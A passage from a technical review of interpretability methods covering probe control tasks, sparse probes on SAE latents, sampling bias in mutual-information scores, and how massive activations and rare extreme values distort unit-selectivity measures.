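Researchers still use control tasks, though newer models have replaced the ones they were invented for. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original design to parts of speech, with one fixed random tag per word. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy, but describes a control task only as random labels for inputs. Taken literally, this would give every input its own random label, and no probe could predict the labels of new inputs, however much it had memorised. Control accuracy would be at chance for every probe, so selectivity would just be accuracy minus a constant and would no longer work as a check.

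*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to control for position in the reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning (copying it into another run) will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, with ROC areas higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

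This control measures what the probe detects beyond one named nuisance, much as Pimentel and colleagues measured what BERT adds to the word. The result is easier to interpret than a general measure of memorising power, and the control also works for a single unit. To check whether the sports unit responds to length, one could shuffle the labels among stories of equal length and see how far the unit's ROC area exceeds the shuffled result.

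### A good probe doesn't identify a good unit

When a probe reads many units, its accuracy measures how well they separate a concept together. Suppose 400 units have Gaussian activations with independent noise, and each has a d′ of only 0.2. Any one of them gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54, barely better than guessing, but their sum has a d′ of 0.2 × √400 = 4 and a balanced accuracy of 0.98. The concept is therefore easy to read from the layer, even though no single unit separates it well enough to be labelled with it.

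The probe's weights don't reliably show which units separate the concept either. If two units always have the same activation, the probe can divide the weight between them in any way without changing its predictions. A unit can also get a large weight without responding to the concept. Say one unit's activation is the concept (0 or 1) plus noise, and another's is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept perfectly, so the two weights are equally large, although the noise unit has a ROC area of 0.5. Some concepts can be read only from such combinations of units.

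### Sparse probes

A *k*-sparse probe can read only *k* units. With *k* = 1, it works much like the single-unit scores above, because it finds the best unit and cutoff. Raising *k* shows how widely the concept is spread across units. The table compares the 400 weak units with a pair of latents that each fire on a different half of the sports stories and never on other stories.

| Units the probe may read | Pair of latents | 400 weak units |
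|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.98 |

A probe on all units would score almost the same in both cases. The sparse probes show that two latents account for the concept completely in one case, while in the other it is spread over hundreds of units.

Testing every combination of units is rarely feasible, so researchers usually rank units by a simple score, such as the difference of means, and train the probe on the top *k*. With tens of thousands of latents, some will rank highly by luck, so researchers have to measure the probe's accuracy on new data. The ranking also misses units that help only in combination. In the example with the noise unit, that unit has a difference of means of 0, so the ranking would never select it.

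SAEs should do well with small *k* if their latents correspond to concepts. Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE with one-latent classifiers, which are sparse probes with *k* = 1. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including sparse probing. It found that SAEs that scored better on the usual training measures, such as how accurately they rebuild activations, weren't reliably better on practical tests.

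A harder test is whether probes on SAE latents beat probes on the original activations. The latents are computed from those activations, so they can't contain more information, but they could make it easier to use. This should help most when labelled data are scarce or unreliable, because a probe that uses a few relevant latents has less to learn. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no concept. They compared the probes under four conditions: little training data, rare concepts, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

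SAE probes performed best on some datasets. To test whether this was useful in practice, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, first from ordinary probes alone and then from ordinary and SAE probes together. Adding SAE probes did not consistently improve results in any of the four conditions. Someone who only wants to detect a concept therefore has little reason to train an SAE first.

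The result counts less against the claim that individual latents represent concepts. An ordinary probe can combine thousands of activations, including many weak signals like the 400 units above, so it may detect a concept more accurately than a single latent that describes the concept well. Still, the result means that high accuracy from an SAE probe is weak evidence for the SAE unless the same report gives an ordinary probe's accuracy on the same data.

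## Estimating the scores from limited data

The example unit's scores so far come from its true probabilities. Researchers studying a real unit have only a sample of labelled inputs, so they calculate the score from the observed frequencies instead, which gives the plug-in estimate. For most separability scores, this estimate is too high on average, so a unit that carries no information about a concept can appear to carry some.

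### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

If a unit responds the same way to sports stories and to all others, its true mutual information with the label is zero. In a sample, its response frequencies for the two groups will still differ a little by chance. Mutual information can't be negative, so these differences can only raise the estimate.

The size of the error follows from entropy. Samples tend to look less varied than their source, partly because they miss rare values, so the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low. With *m* possible values and *N* inputs, the shortfall is about (*m* − 1)/(2*N*) nats. Mutual information equals *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*,*Y*). If we sort activations into *B* bins and there are two labels, the joint entropy has 2*B* possible values. Subtracting it makes the estimate too high by (2*B* − 1)/(2*N*), while the two separate entropies make it too low by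 (*B* − 1)/(2*N*) and 1/(2*N*). In bits, this leaves

bias ≈ (*B* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2)

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the general version, which replaces *B* − 1 with (*r* − 1)(*s* − 1) for variables with *r* and *s* values. With 20 bins, a unit that carries no information about the concept scores on average 0.069 bits at *N* = 200 and 0.007 bits at *N* = 2,000, compared with the example unit's true score of 0.161 bits.

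Bâ also links the bias to a standard test of independence. If the unit and the label are unrelated, 2*N* times the estimate in nats roughly follows a chi-square distribution with (*r* − 1)(*s* − 1) degrees of freedom, and dividing the mean of that distribution by 2*N* gives the bias. At *N* = 200 with 20 bins, about one uninformative unit in twenty scores above 0.11 bits by chance.

The simplest correction is to subtract the expected bias. If the number of bins is fixed, this bias is a constant, so subtracting it doesn't make the estimate noisier. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) describes two common variants for entropy. The Miller–Madow correction estimates the number of possible values from the data, and the jackknife recomputes the estimate with each input left out in turn.

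The formula assumes that every combination of bin and label can occur, as *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) states. The example unit never has an activation of 10 on non-sports stories, so only five of the six combinations are possible. This halves the bias at *N* = 200, from 0.0072 bits to 0.0036.

The formula also needs several inputs per combination. For 2,048 bins and 200 inputs, it gives a bias of 7.4 bits, although mutual information with two labels can't exceed 1 bit. The estimate saturates instead. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes this for networks whose neurons are either active or at zero. It sorts inputs by their pattern of active neurons and divides the number of patterns that occur by the number of inputs. As this ratio approaches 1, almost every input has its own pattern, and the estimate approaches the full entropy of the label whether or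 not the network has learned anything. The standard corrections don't fix this. The estimate would also saturate for one unit's unbinned activations if no two were equal. Counting the bins that contain a single input is a quick way to detect this problem.

Another difficulty in correcting for the number of possible values is that the number seen in a sample is only a lower bound on the true number, as *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) points out.

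### Other scores

Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same bias, because it equals mutual information when the weights match. Taking the square root to get the distance makes the bias look larger. An uninformative unit with 20 bins has an estimated Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.26 at *N* = 200 and 0.08 at *N* = 2,000, while the example unit's true distance is 0.40. KL divergence has a worse problem, because it is infinite whenever a bin contains concept inputs but no contrast inputs, and this happens more often in small samples.

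The empirical Wasserstein distance is also above zero for identical distributions. Two samples of 100 activations from the same normal distribution are about 0.18 standard deviations apart on average, and two samples of 1,000 are about 0.06 apart. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as much data removes only about two thirds of it. The bias in estimated mutual information shrinks faster, in inverse proportion to *N*.

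The signed difference of means and the ROC area don't have this upward bias. For an uninformative unit, they average 0 and 0.5, the correct values. But the bias returns if researchers ignore the sign of the difference or treat a ROC area of 0.4 as equivalent to 0.6.

Held-out probe scores are instead biased downward, because a probe's accuracy and its bound on mutual information are both lower limits. They tend to fall further short when the probe has few training examples. Computing both a plug-in estimate and a held-out bound is useful because the true value lies between them on average. A wide gap means there is too little data or a poor choice of bins or probe.

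### Place cells with few spikes

The bias is especially large for units that are rarely active. Sheintuch and colleagues studied it in the hippocampus of nine mice that ran back and forth along tracks in 20-minute sessions. They recorded the cells with calcium imaging, which detects activity from fluorescence and misses many spikes. The place cells were active in fewer than 1% of the 50-millisecond time bins, or about 27 bins per session. They scored the cells with the place-cell index of Skaggs and colleagues, in bits per spike. One cell with no significant preference for any place scored higher than a cell with a clear preference, because the first cell fired less.

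To measure the bias, Sheintuch and colleagues simulated cells with known place preferences along the real paths of the mice. They also tested the corrections on real cells by joining six sessions into a two-hour recording and treating the index from the full recording as nearly correct. The table shows the mean errors, in bits per spike, from 20 minutes of data.

| Estimate | Simulated cells | Real cells |
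|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | +0.26 | – |
| Minus the shuffled score | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Older extrapolation | +0.18 | +0.09 |
| Minus a scaled shuffled score | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Bounded extrapolation | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Any score that remains after shuffling must be due to chance, but subtracting it overcorrected the estimate, changing the error from +0.26 to −0.21. The shuffled score must therefore have averaged about 0.47, nearly twice the bias it was supposed to measure. The first-order formula gives a similar figure, 0.51, for a cell with no place preference whose 27 spikes are spread over the 20 track positions in the analysis.

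The shuffled score is too large because a real place cell fires in only a few positions, while its shuffled spikes can fall anywhere on the track. Shuffling the example unit's labels has the same effect, since an activation of 10 can then occur on non-sports stories too, making all six combinations possible. At *N* = 200, the shuffled score averages 0.0072 bits, twice the true bias of 0.0036.

The first of the two new corrections estimates how much smaller the true bias is. Let *I*(*t*) be the plug-in score from *t* minutes of data and *S*(*t*) the shuffled score. If the true bias is a constant fraction *r* of the shuffled score, two durations are enough to find it:

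*r* = [*I*(*t*₁) − *I*(*t*₂)] / [*S*(*t*₁) − *S*(*t*₂)]

The corrected score is *I*(*t*₂) − *r S*(*t*₂), where *t*₂ is the full duration. The second correction computes the plug-in score for many durations *t*, fits the curve *a* + *b*/(1 + *ct*) and reports *a*, the value for unlimited data. The older extrapolation fitted *a* + *b*/*t* + *c*/*t*², which grows without limit as *t* approaches zero. This curve fits short recordings badly because real scores are bounded.

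These corrections work much better for the average across cells than for any one cell. The errors of individual simulated cells still had a standard deviation of 0.27 bits per spike, about the same as the difference between two simulated recordings of one cell. Correcting the average error can still change a conclusion. The plug-in scores showed no relation between a place cell's peak firing rate and its information per spike, while both corrected scores rose clearly with the peak rate. The larger bias of the less active cells had hidden the trend.

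Some researchers instead report how many standard deviations a score lies above the mean of its shuffled values. Sheintuch and colleagues found that this doesn't remove the dependence on sample size, because shuffled scores vary less when there is more data. The same cell therefore gets a higher value in a longer recording.

### Rarely active latents

SAE latents, like these place cells, are silent almost all the time, so their scores probably have the same bias, although Sheintuch and colleagues didn't study artificial networks. A latent that is active on 1% of 2,000 inputs has only 20 activations, and a score that drops the zeros or divides by the latent's activity depends entirely on those 20. Keeping the zeros limits the bias to about 0.007 bits with 20 bins, but it also makes the true score tiny. If the labels are equally common, even a latent that fires at that rate and only on the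 concept has a true score of just 0.010 bits.

Ranking latents by a plug-in score per activation is therefore likely to favour those that rarely fire, and comparing a dense layer with a sparse one is likely to favour the sparse layer. Taking the same number of activations from each unit would make the biases more similar but would not eliminate them.

### Bins, kernels and neighbours

Using more bins preserves more of the true score but adds more bias. For a unit with Gaussian activations and a d′ of 1, the true score is 0.16 bits. Two bins, split halfway between the means, preserve only 0.11 bits. Twenty bins preserve nearly all of the 0.16 bits, but with 200 inputs they add a bias of 0.07, so the estimate averages about 0.23. With 2,000 inputs, the estimate would average 0.17, and twenty bins would be a good choice.

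Equal-width bins are simple, but a few outliers can make them so wide that most activations fall into one or two. Quantile bins each contain the same number of inputs. The bin an input falls into depends only on the order of the activations, so stretching the scale unevenly doesn't change it.

Kernel density estimation avoids bin edges by replacing each activation with a small bump and adding up the bumps. The width of the bumps has the same effect as bin width, because wide bumps blur real differences between concepts and narrow ones preserve differences due to chance.

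The KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, uses distances between neighbours instead. In the version for discrete labels, the calculation for each input goes as follows:

1. Find the distance from its activation to the *k*-th nearest activation with the same label.
2. Count the inputs with any label within that distance. Call this number *m*.
3. Compare *m* with *k*.

If the unit separates the labels well, nearly all the neighbours have the same label and *m* is close to *k*. If the unit carries no information about the labels and they are equally common, *m* is about 2*k*. The estimate in nats is ψ(*N*) + ψ(*k*) − ⟨ψ(*N_y*)⟩ − ⟨ψ(*m*)⟩, where *N_y* is the number of inputs with the same label, the angle brackets are averages over inputs, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. The neighbourhoods are narrower where the data are denser, so the method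 doesn't require choosing a bin width.

In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues compared binning with KSG on three trained image models. They computed InfoM and InfoC, two scores that combine the mutual information of many units to rate a whole representation. Changing the binning changed both scores drastically, and they saw no clear basis for choosing a binning. With KSG, the scores hardly depended on *k*, and the researchers used *k* = 3.

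A stable estimate can still be inaccurate, and accuracy can't be checked directly in a trained model because the true mutual information is unknown. Simulations allow a direct check. In *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) simulated six factors and six units, each an increasing function of one factor, and made the functions more and more nonlinear. Each unit still depended on only one factor, so the correct score was perfect throughout. Most scores based on binned mutual information declined. A version of one of them that used KSG stayed steady for longer, then declined gradually. Equal-width bins would explain the early decline, because a steep function puts most values into a few bins. Quantile bins should not have been affected, because an increasing function preserves the order of the values.

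Julka and colleagues propose a third approach for their own metric, which is to train a neural network to maximise a lower bound on mutual information. The metric's score stayed at 1 throughout that test. They also measured how many inputs the metrics need. Most metrics gave stable scores from around 10,000 inputs, while those based on trained predictors needed more.

Mutual information ignores scale, so even an accurate estimate can be high for a unit that hardly varies. Hsu and colleagues found units that had substantial scores for background colour or camera height, although changing those units had no effect on the image. They therefore excluded any continuous unit whose range was less than a twentieth of the largest range. On one dataset, this raised a model's InfoM from 0.47 to 0.71.

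Normalising the score can make it depend on the bins a second time. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, divide a unit's information about the input by the logarithm of the number of bins. They advise against dividing by the unit's own entropy, because a less informative unit can then score higher if its entropy is low. Scores normalised by the logarithm are comparable only if they use the same number of bins.

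Neighbour methods also work for responses that aren't single numbers, as long as a distance can be defined between them. *Estimating mutual information for spike trains* (2023) applies one to neurons responding to bird song. Its estimator's bias for a neuron that carries no information can be calculated exactly and subtracted.

### Zeros in SAE latents

All these methods have trouble with a latent that is exactly 0 on 99% of inputs. With 20 quantile bins, all 19 edges fall at zero. Kernel density estimation spreads the zeros into a bump that can cover weak activations and impossible negative ones. For KSG, the distance from a zero to its third-nearest neighbour is zero, but far more than three inputs are at that distance, so the formula uses the wrong *k*.

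Splitting the information into two parts avoids this. Let *A* be 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. Then

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *I*(*A*;*Y*) + P(*A* = 1) × *I*(*X*;*Y* | *A* = 1)

The first part is the information in whether the latent fires, and estimating it requires only a four-cell table. The second is the information in how strongly it fires, and estimating it requires bins or neighbours only for the active inputs. For the example unit with equally common labels, the sum is 0.147 + 0.3 × 0.048 = 0.161 bits. Reporting the two parts separately shows when a latent has plenty of data for the first but almost none for the second.

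For their method of editing activations, Fereidouni and colleagues use 2,048 equal-width bins for each unit and concept, followed by kernel smoothing. They present the number of bins as a trade-off between accuracy and computation. If they computed their separability score from the same bins, sampling noise also matters. Without smoothing, the first-order formula predicts a score of 0.14 for a unit that carries no information on AG News, which has four topics and 120,000 training examples. On Emotions, which has six concepts and 16,000 examples, it predicts 0.42, more than the 0.322 they report for the original model. The formula overstates the bias when many bins are empty, and smoothing reduces the bias, so these figures show only that it could be large.

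The sparse latents would be affected far more. If the zeros are dropped, as they appear to have been, the average latent in the smaller SAE has only about 700 activations on DBpedia, spread over 2,048 bins and 14 topics. Most occupied bins would contain one or two activations, which could come from at most two topics. Without smoothing, a latent with bell-shaped activations unrelated to the topic would score about 0.93. The reported average is 0.621, so smoothing or a different choice of bins must have removed much of this bias, but the paper does not show how much remains.

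Like the automatic score of 1, this could explain why SAEs score higher. Shuffling the topic labels and recomputing the layer averages would test it. If the SAEs still scored well above the original model, at least that much of their advantage would be an artefact.

### Searching thousands of units

Choosing the highest-scoring unit adds another upward bias. At *N* = 200 with 20 bins, an uninformative unit scores 0.069 bits on average, but the highest score among 16,000 such units would be about 0.19, which is more than the example unit's true score of 0.161. Subtracting the average bias from this highest score still leaves about 0.12 bits that are due to chance.

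Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, tried to account for such a search. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to a single concept, such as one's grandmother. They searched TabPFN, a model for data in tables, which they used to predict what would happen to emergency patients. The concepts were diagnostic codes, including broad groups such as transport accidents. For each of the 2,304 neurons and each concept, they computed two scores:

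- Surprisal starts from the share of neurons whose mutual information with the concept is at least as high as this neuron's, and takes the negative logarithm. The top neuron for a concept gets log 2,304 = 7.74.
- Selectivity is the neuron's surprisal for one concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts.

When neurons are ranked within a concept, a bias that is the same for all of them doesn't affect the ranks. Knauer and Rodner don't mention this advantage.

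If no neuron prefers any concept, and the scores are independent and identically distributed across neurons and across concepts, both scores have known distributions. With *C* concepts, the chance of a selectivity of at least *s* is (1 − *s*)^(*C* − 1). Knauer and Rodner took the smaller of the two p-values and multiplied it by the number of tests, 2 × 2,304 × *C*. This Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positive in the whole search. For each of four prediction tasks, they then reported the neuron–concept pair with the best combination of the two scores.

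| Task | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital conditions | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalization | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are significant. Of all 2,304 neurons, the one for critical outcomes was the most informative about transport accidents, but it was not selective for them. Knauer and Rodner conclude that some neurons are moderately selective but none is a grandmother cell.

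Surprisal could not have reached significance in this test. Its smallest possible p-value is 1/2,304, and multiplying that by 2 × 2,304 × *C* gives 2*C*, which is always above 1. Significance therefore depends only on selectivity, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge.

The selectivity p-values depend on the independence assumptions, which Knauer and Rodner list among their limitations. Neurons in the same network share inputs, and diagnoses are related to each other. If a p-value is wrong, multiplying it by the number of tests doesn't correct it. Some diagnoses are also rare, so a neuron's rank for them may be based on a few patients. The p-value of 0.000002 is best read as a reason to test that neuron on new patients, which Knauer and Rodner don't report doing.

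Shuffling the diagnoses among patients would avoid the independence assumptions. If we move each patient's complete set of diagnoses to a randomly chosen patient, we break only the link between neurons and diagnoses and keep the correlations within each group. Recording the highest selectivity in the whole network for each shuffle gives a threshold that accounts for the search across neurons and diagnoses. This tests a slightly different hypothesis, that the neurons carry no information about the diagnoses at all.

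### A procedure for reporting a score

1. **Split the data before looking at any scores.** Use one part to search for units and choose the bins, and the other to score the units that were found. The second score doesn't benefit from the luck of the search. Keep all tokens from a document in the same part, because they aren't independent.

2. **Shuffle the labels and recompute everything.** Shuffle whole documents if the labels apply to documents. For labels that vary within a document, shift the sequence of labels by a random amount, much as Sheintuch and colleagues shifted spike trains in time. Apply every step to the shuffled data, including any rule for rare latents. Compare uncorrected scores with uncorrected shuffled scores, because many bias corrections add noise and, as *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains, this makes a test less likely to detect a real effect.

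3. **Vary the number of bins and the sample size.** Recompute the score with half and a quarter of the data. If it rises as the data shrink, it is still biased. If it keeps rising with more bins, the extra information may be noise. In the place-cell data, the plug-in score kept rising as the bins got smaller, while the corrected scores levelled off at about 32 positions. For rare latents, report the number of activations as well as the number of inputs.

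4. **Correct the bias and keep negative results.** An unbiased estimate of a score near zero will often be below zero. Clawson, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, measured how well activity in the visual cortex of turtles distinguished four shades of a red dot, with 20 presentations of each. Just after a movie started, the corrected mutual information averaged −0.01 bits, which simply means that they detected none. Replacing negative values with zero would make the average too high again.

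5. **Give an interval.** With 200 inputs, a 95% interval for the example unit is about 0.161 ± 0.08 bits, and with 2,000 it is ± 0.025. Researchers often get intervals from the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original one with replacement. It treats chance differences in the original sample as real and then adds new ones, so a plug-in score picks up the bias twice. The bias correction has to be part of the calculation for each new sample.

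6. **Correct for the number of units searched.** A Bonferroni correction for 16,000 units requires p-values below about 0.000003, which would take some 320,000 shuffles. Recording the highest score among all units in each shuffle needs far fewer. With 1,000 shuffles, a unit is significant at the 5% level if its score exceeds all but the 50 highest of these maxima. If the search covered several layers, concepts or pooling rules, the maximum has to cover them too.

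## How rare, extreme activations change the scores

Suppose the example unit's rare activation rises from 10 to 100. It still occurs on a tenth of sports stories and on no others, so the unit is no better at telling the two groups apart. Several scores change anyway:

| Score | Top activation 10 | Top activation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance, difference of means | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| d′ | 0.63 | 0.49 |
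| Difference of means divided by their sum | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Place-cell index (bits per unit of activation) | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| ROC area | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The Wasserstein distance is now (0.4 × 1) + (0.1 × 99) = 10.3, and 96% of it comes from the tail. This makes the distance hard to estimate. In a sample of 100 sports stories, typically 4 to 16 will reach an activation of 100, so the estimated distance can range from about 4 to 16.

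d′ falls because the difference of means grows about eightfold, while the standard deviation grows tenfold. If the top activation were only 1, d′ would be 0.97. As it grows without limit, d′ approaches √(2*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of concept inputs in the tail. This is 0.47 for a tail of 10% and only 0.14 for a tail of 1%.

The two indices built from means approach their maximum of 1, because the mean on other stories (0.1) becomes negligible next to the mean on sports stories. The last three scores don't change, because they depend only on the probabilities and the order of the activations.

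A trained probe may still do worse than the best balanced accuracy suggests. Researchers often divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation before training. Activations of 0 and 1 are then about 0.46 apart if the top activation is 10, but only 0.05 if it is 100. If training also penalises large weights, the probe may not use the difference between 0 and 1.

### KL divergence and near-impossible values

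The formula for KL divergence doesn't contain the activation values either. But to estimate it for continuous activations, we have to estimate how likely an extreme value is in the contrast set, usually from a fitted curve.

Suppose contrast activations follow a standard Gaussian, and concept activations follow the same Gaussian on 99% of inputs. On the other 1%, concept activations follow a second Gaussian with the same variance, centred far out in the tail of the first.

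| Centre of the 1% | KL, present to absent (nats) | Jensen–Shannon (bits) | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| 20 | 1.94 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 49.9 | 0.005 | 0.505 |

A unit whose activations all shift by two standard deviations has a KL divergence of 2 nats and a balanced accuracy of 0.84. The unit in the second row has about the same KL divergence, although it is unusual on only 1% of concept inputs. Under a Gaussian, the evidence from an activation grows with the square of its distance from the mean, so 1% of inputs can contribute almost the entire score.

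No dataset could confirm that evidence, because a Gaussian gives values beyond 10 standard deviations a probability below 10⁻²³. If the bulk of the activations followed a Laplace distribution with the same variance but heavier tails, the KL in the first row would be 0.07 nats instead of 0.44. For a unit like this, the KL divergence depends mostly on which distribution is chosen to model the bulk.

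### One outlier can flatten a histogram

The estimated Jensen–Shannon divergence is robust to outliers only if the bins separate ordinary activations. Twenty equal-width bins from 0 to 10 put the example unit's three activations in three different bins, which gives the correct 0.161 bits. If the top activation is 100, each bin is 5 wide, so 0 and 1 share the first bin and the estimate falls to 0.052.

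A single corrupted input can distort the estimate even more. Suppose there are 10,000 stories, half of them about sports, and activations again go no higher than 10, except that one corrupted sports story produces an activation of 1,000. The bins are then 50 wide, all the other stories fall into the first one, and the estimate is about 0.0001 bits. More bins would help, but they add bias.

We can instead transform the activations before binning. For the version of the unit with a top activation of 100, this gives:

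| Treatment | Jensen–Shannon, 20 equal-width bins | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 10.3 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.161 | 1.3 |
| Clipped at 1 | 0.147 | 0.4 |
| Replaced by ranks | 0.161 | 0.21 |

Clipping replaces every activation above a limit with the limit. It preserves the gaps between ordinary activations and the number of extreme ones, but discards how extreme they are. The limit shouldn't depend on the standard deviation, which the outliers inflate. Here, a limit of 2.5 standard deviations above the mean activation across all stories would be about 60, and activations of 0 and 1 would still share a bin. A percentile is better, but it has to be low enough to clip the extreme activations. Clipping at the 99th percentile would change nothing here, because 5% of all stories reach 100 when the two groups are equally common.

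Ranking the activations discards the sizes of the gaps between them. Putting the ranks into equal-width bins is much the same as putting the activations into quantile bins, which an outlier can't stretch. Quantile bins work poorly when the tail is smaller than one bin. For the unit with 1% of its concept activations far out in the tail, 20 quantile bins mix those activations with ordinary ones and preserve only 0.0003 of the 0.005 bits.

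Leaving out extreme activations can remove the clearest evidence. To remove a concept from a model, Fereidouni and colleagues weaken each activation according to how probable the concept is at that value. They do this only within 2.5 standard deviations of the concept's mean, because their density estimates are less reliable further out. For a Gaussian unit, this leaves out about 1% of the concept's activations. For the original example unit, the range ends at 8.7, so the method would not change an activation of 10, even though 10 is the only value that proves a story is about sports.

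### Massive activations in language models

An activation 100 times the usual size is realistic. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 24 open models from eight families. They adopted the definition that an activation is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude for the same token. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one massive activation. The largest in Gemma3-27B-it was 696,320, for a token whose median magnitude was 31.

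Model size did not reliably predict these peaks. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than dense models of similar size. When Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on random subsets of the texts for four of the models, the peaks kept the same order of magnitude, so they weren't caused by a few unusual texts. Training also matters, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) mentions a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers after training with a different optimizer.

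The histogram problem also occurs in quantization, which stores activations as low-precision integers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a few extreme values can dominate the shared scale and leave too little resolution for typical ones.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that massive activations occur at a single token position and hardly change from one input to another. They should therefore carry little information about most concepts, but they can still distort a score. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10,000 on the first token of every passage and near 1 on all others. Its maximum over a passage is 10,000 whatever the passage is about. Its mean is about 500 for a 20-token passage and 250 for a 40-token passage, so the neuron appears to detect short passages.

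Directions have the same problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction, the first principal component, which they attribute to massive activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the variance along this direction was about 890 times the variance in all other directions combined. A concept direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the first principal component would still pick up 1% of that component's variance, which is about nine times all the remaining variance in the layer. A d′ or raw Wasserstein distance along the concept direction would therefore mostly reflect massive activations.

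The same imbalance affects how researchers judge SAEs. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In five models, they ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. Of the top 50, about 44 to 48 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

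Leaving out the first token is easy but doesn't always work. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. When Delisle and Tan instead removed the direction before training their SAEs, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Removing the direction before scoring units is probably sensible too, unless the concept varies along it.

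### Object detectors that miss most objects

Massive activations distort scores even when they are unrelated to the concept. When a unit's strongest activations do match the concept, they may represent only a small part of it, which can lead to a different mistake.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested this on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. They recorded 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers (233 in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7) on the 721,536 ImageNet photos that it classified correctly into 1,000 classes. They compared several measures:

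- **Top-image precision** is the share of the 60 most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. Earlier work had called a unit an object detector if a similar score, based on human labels, exceeded 0.75.
- **Class-conditional mean selectivity** is the difference-over-sum index, comparing the class with the highest mean activation with all other images.
- **Maximum informedness** is the share of the class above a cutoff minus the share of other images above it, for the best cutoff and class.
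- **Recall at perfect precision** is the share of the class that activates the unit more than any other image does. A second version allows 5% of the images above the cutoff to be from other classes.

Some units in fc7 looked highly selective on the first two measures. There, 14 units had a top-image precision above 0.9, and 1,487 had a mean selectivity above 0.9. Unit fc7.255 scored 0.97 and 0.90 on these measures, respectively, for Monarch butterflies. But its recall at perfect precision was only 0.08, which no other unit exceeded. At least one image of something else therefore activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

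Unit fc6.1199 also looked like a Monarch detector. Monarchs made up 59 of its top 60 images, and its mean selectivity was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset, and another 72 didn't activate the unit at all.

Lowering the cutoff includes more Monarchs but also more images of other things. The unit's maximum informedness was 0.82, and Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the cutoff that gave this score were not Monarchs. They conclude that the hidden layers contain no object detectors and that top-image precision and mean selectivity are misleading.

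Gale and colleagues are right about the two measures, but their figures show that fc6.1199 separates Monarchs rather well. Its informedness of 0.82 is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 0.91. The unit is still a poor detector because so many images above the cutoff are false alarms. This is partly because only 0.17% of the photos show Monarchs. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in pictures of Monarchs.

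The example unit fails in the same way. Its class-conditional mean selectivity is 0.87, but its maximum informedness is 0.4. In a collection of 10,000 stories, half of them about sports, 500 stories reach an activation of 10, all about sports. Its top-image precision would therefore be 1, even though a threshold of 10 finds only a tenth of the sports stories.

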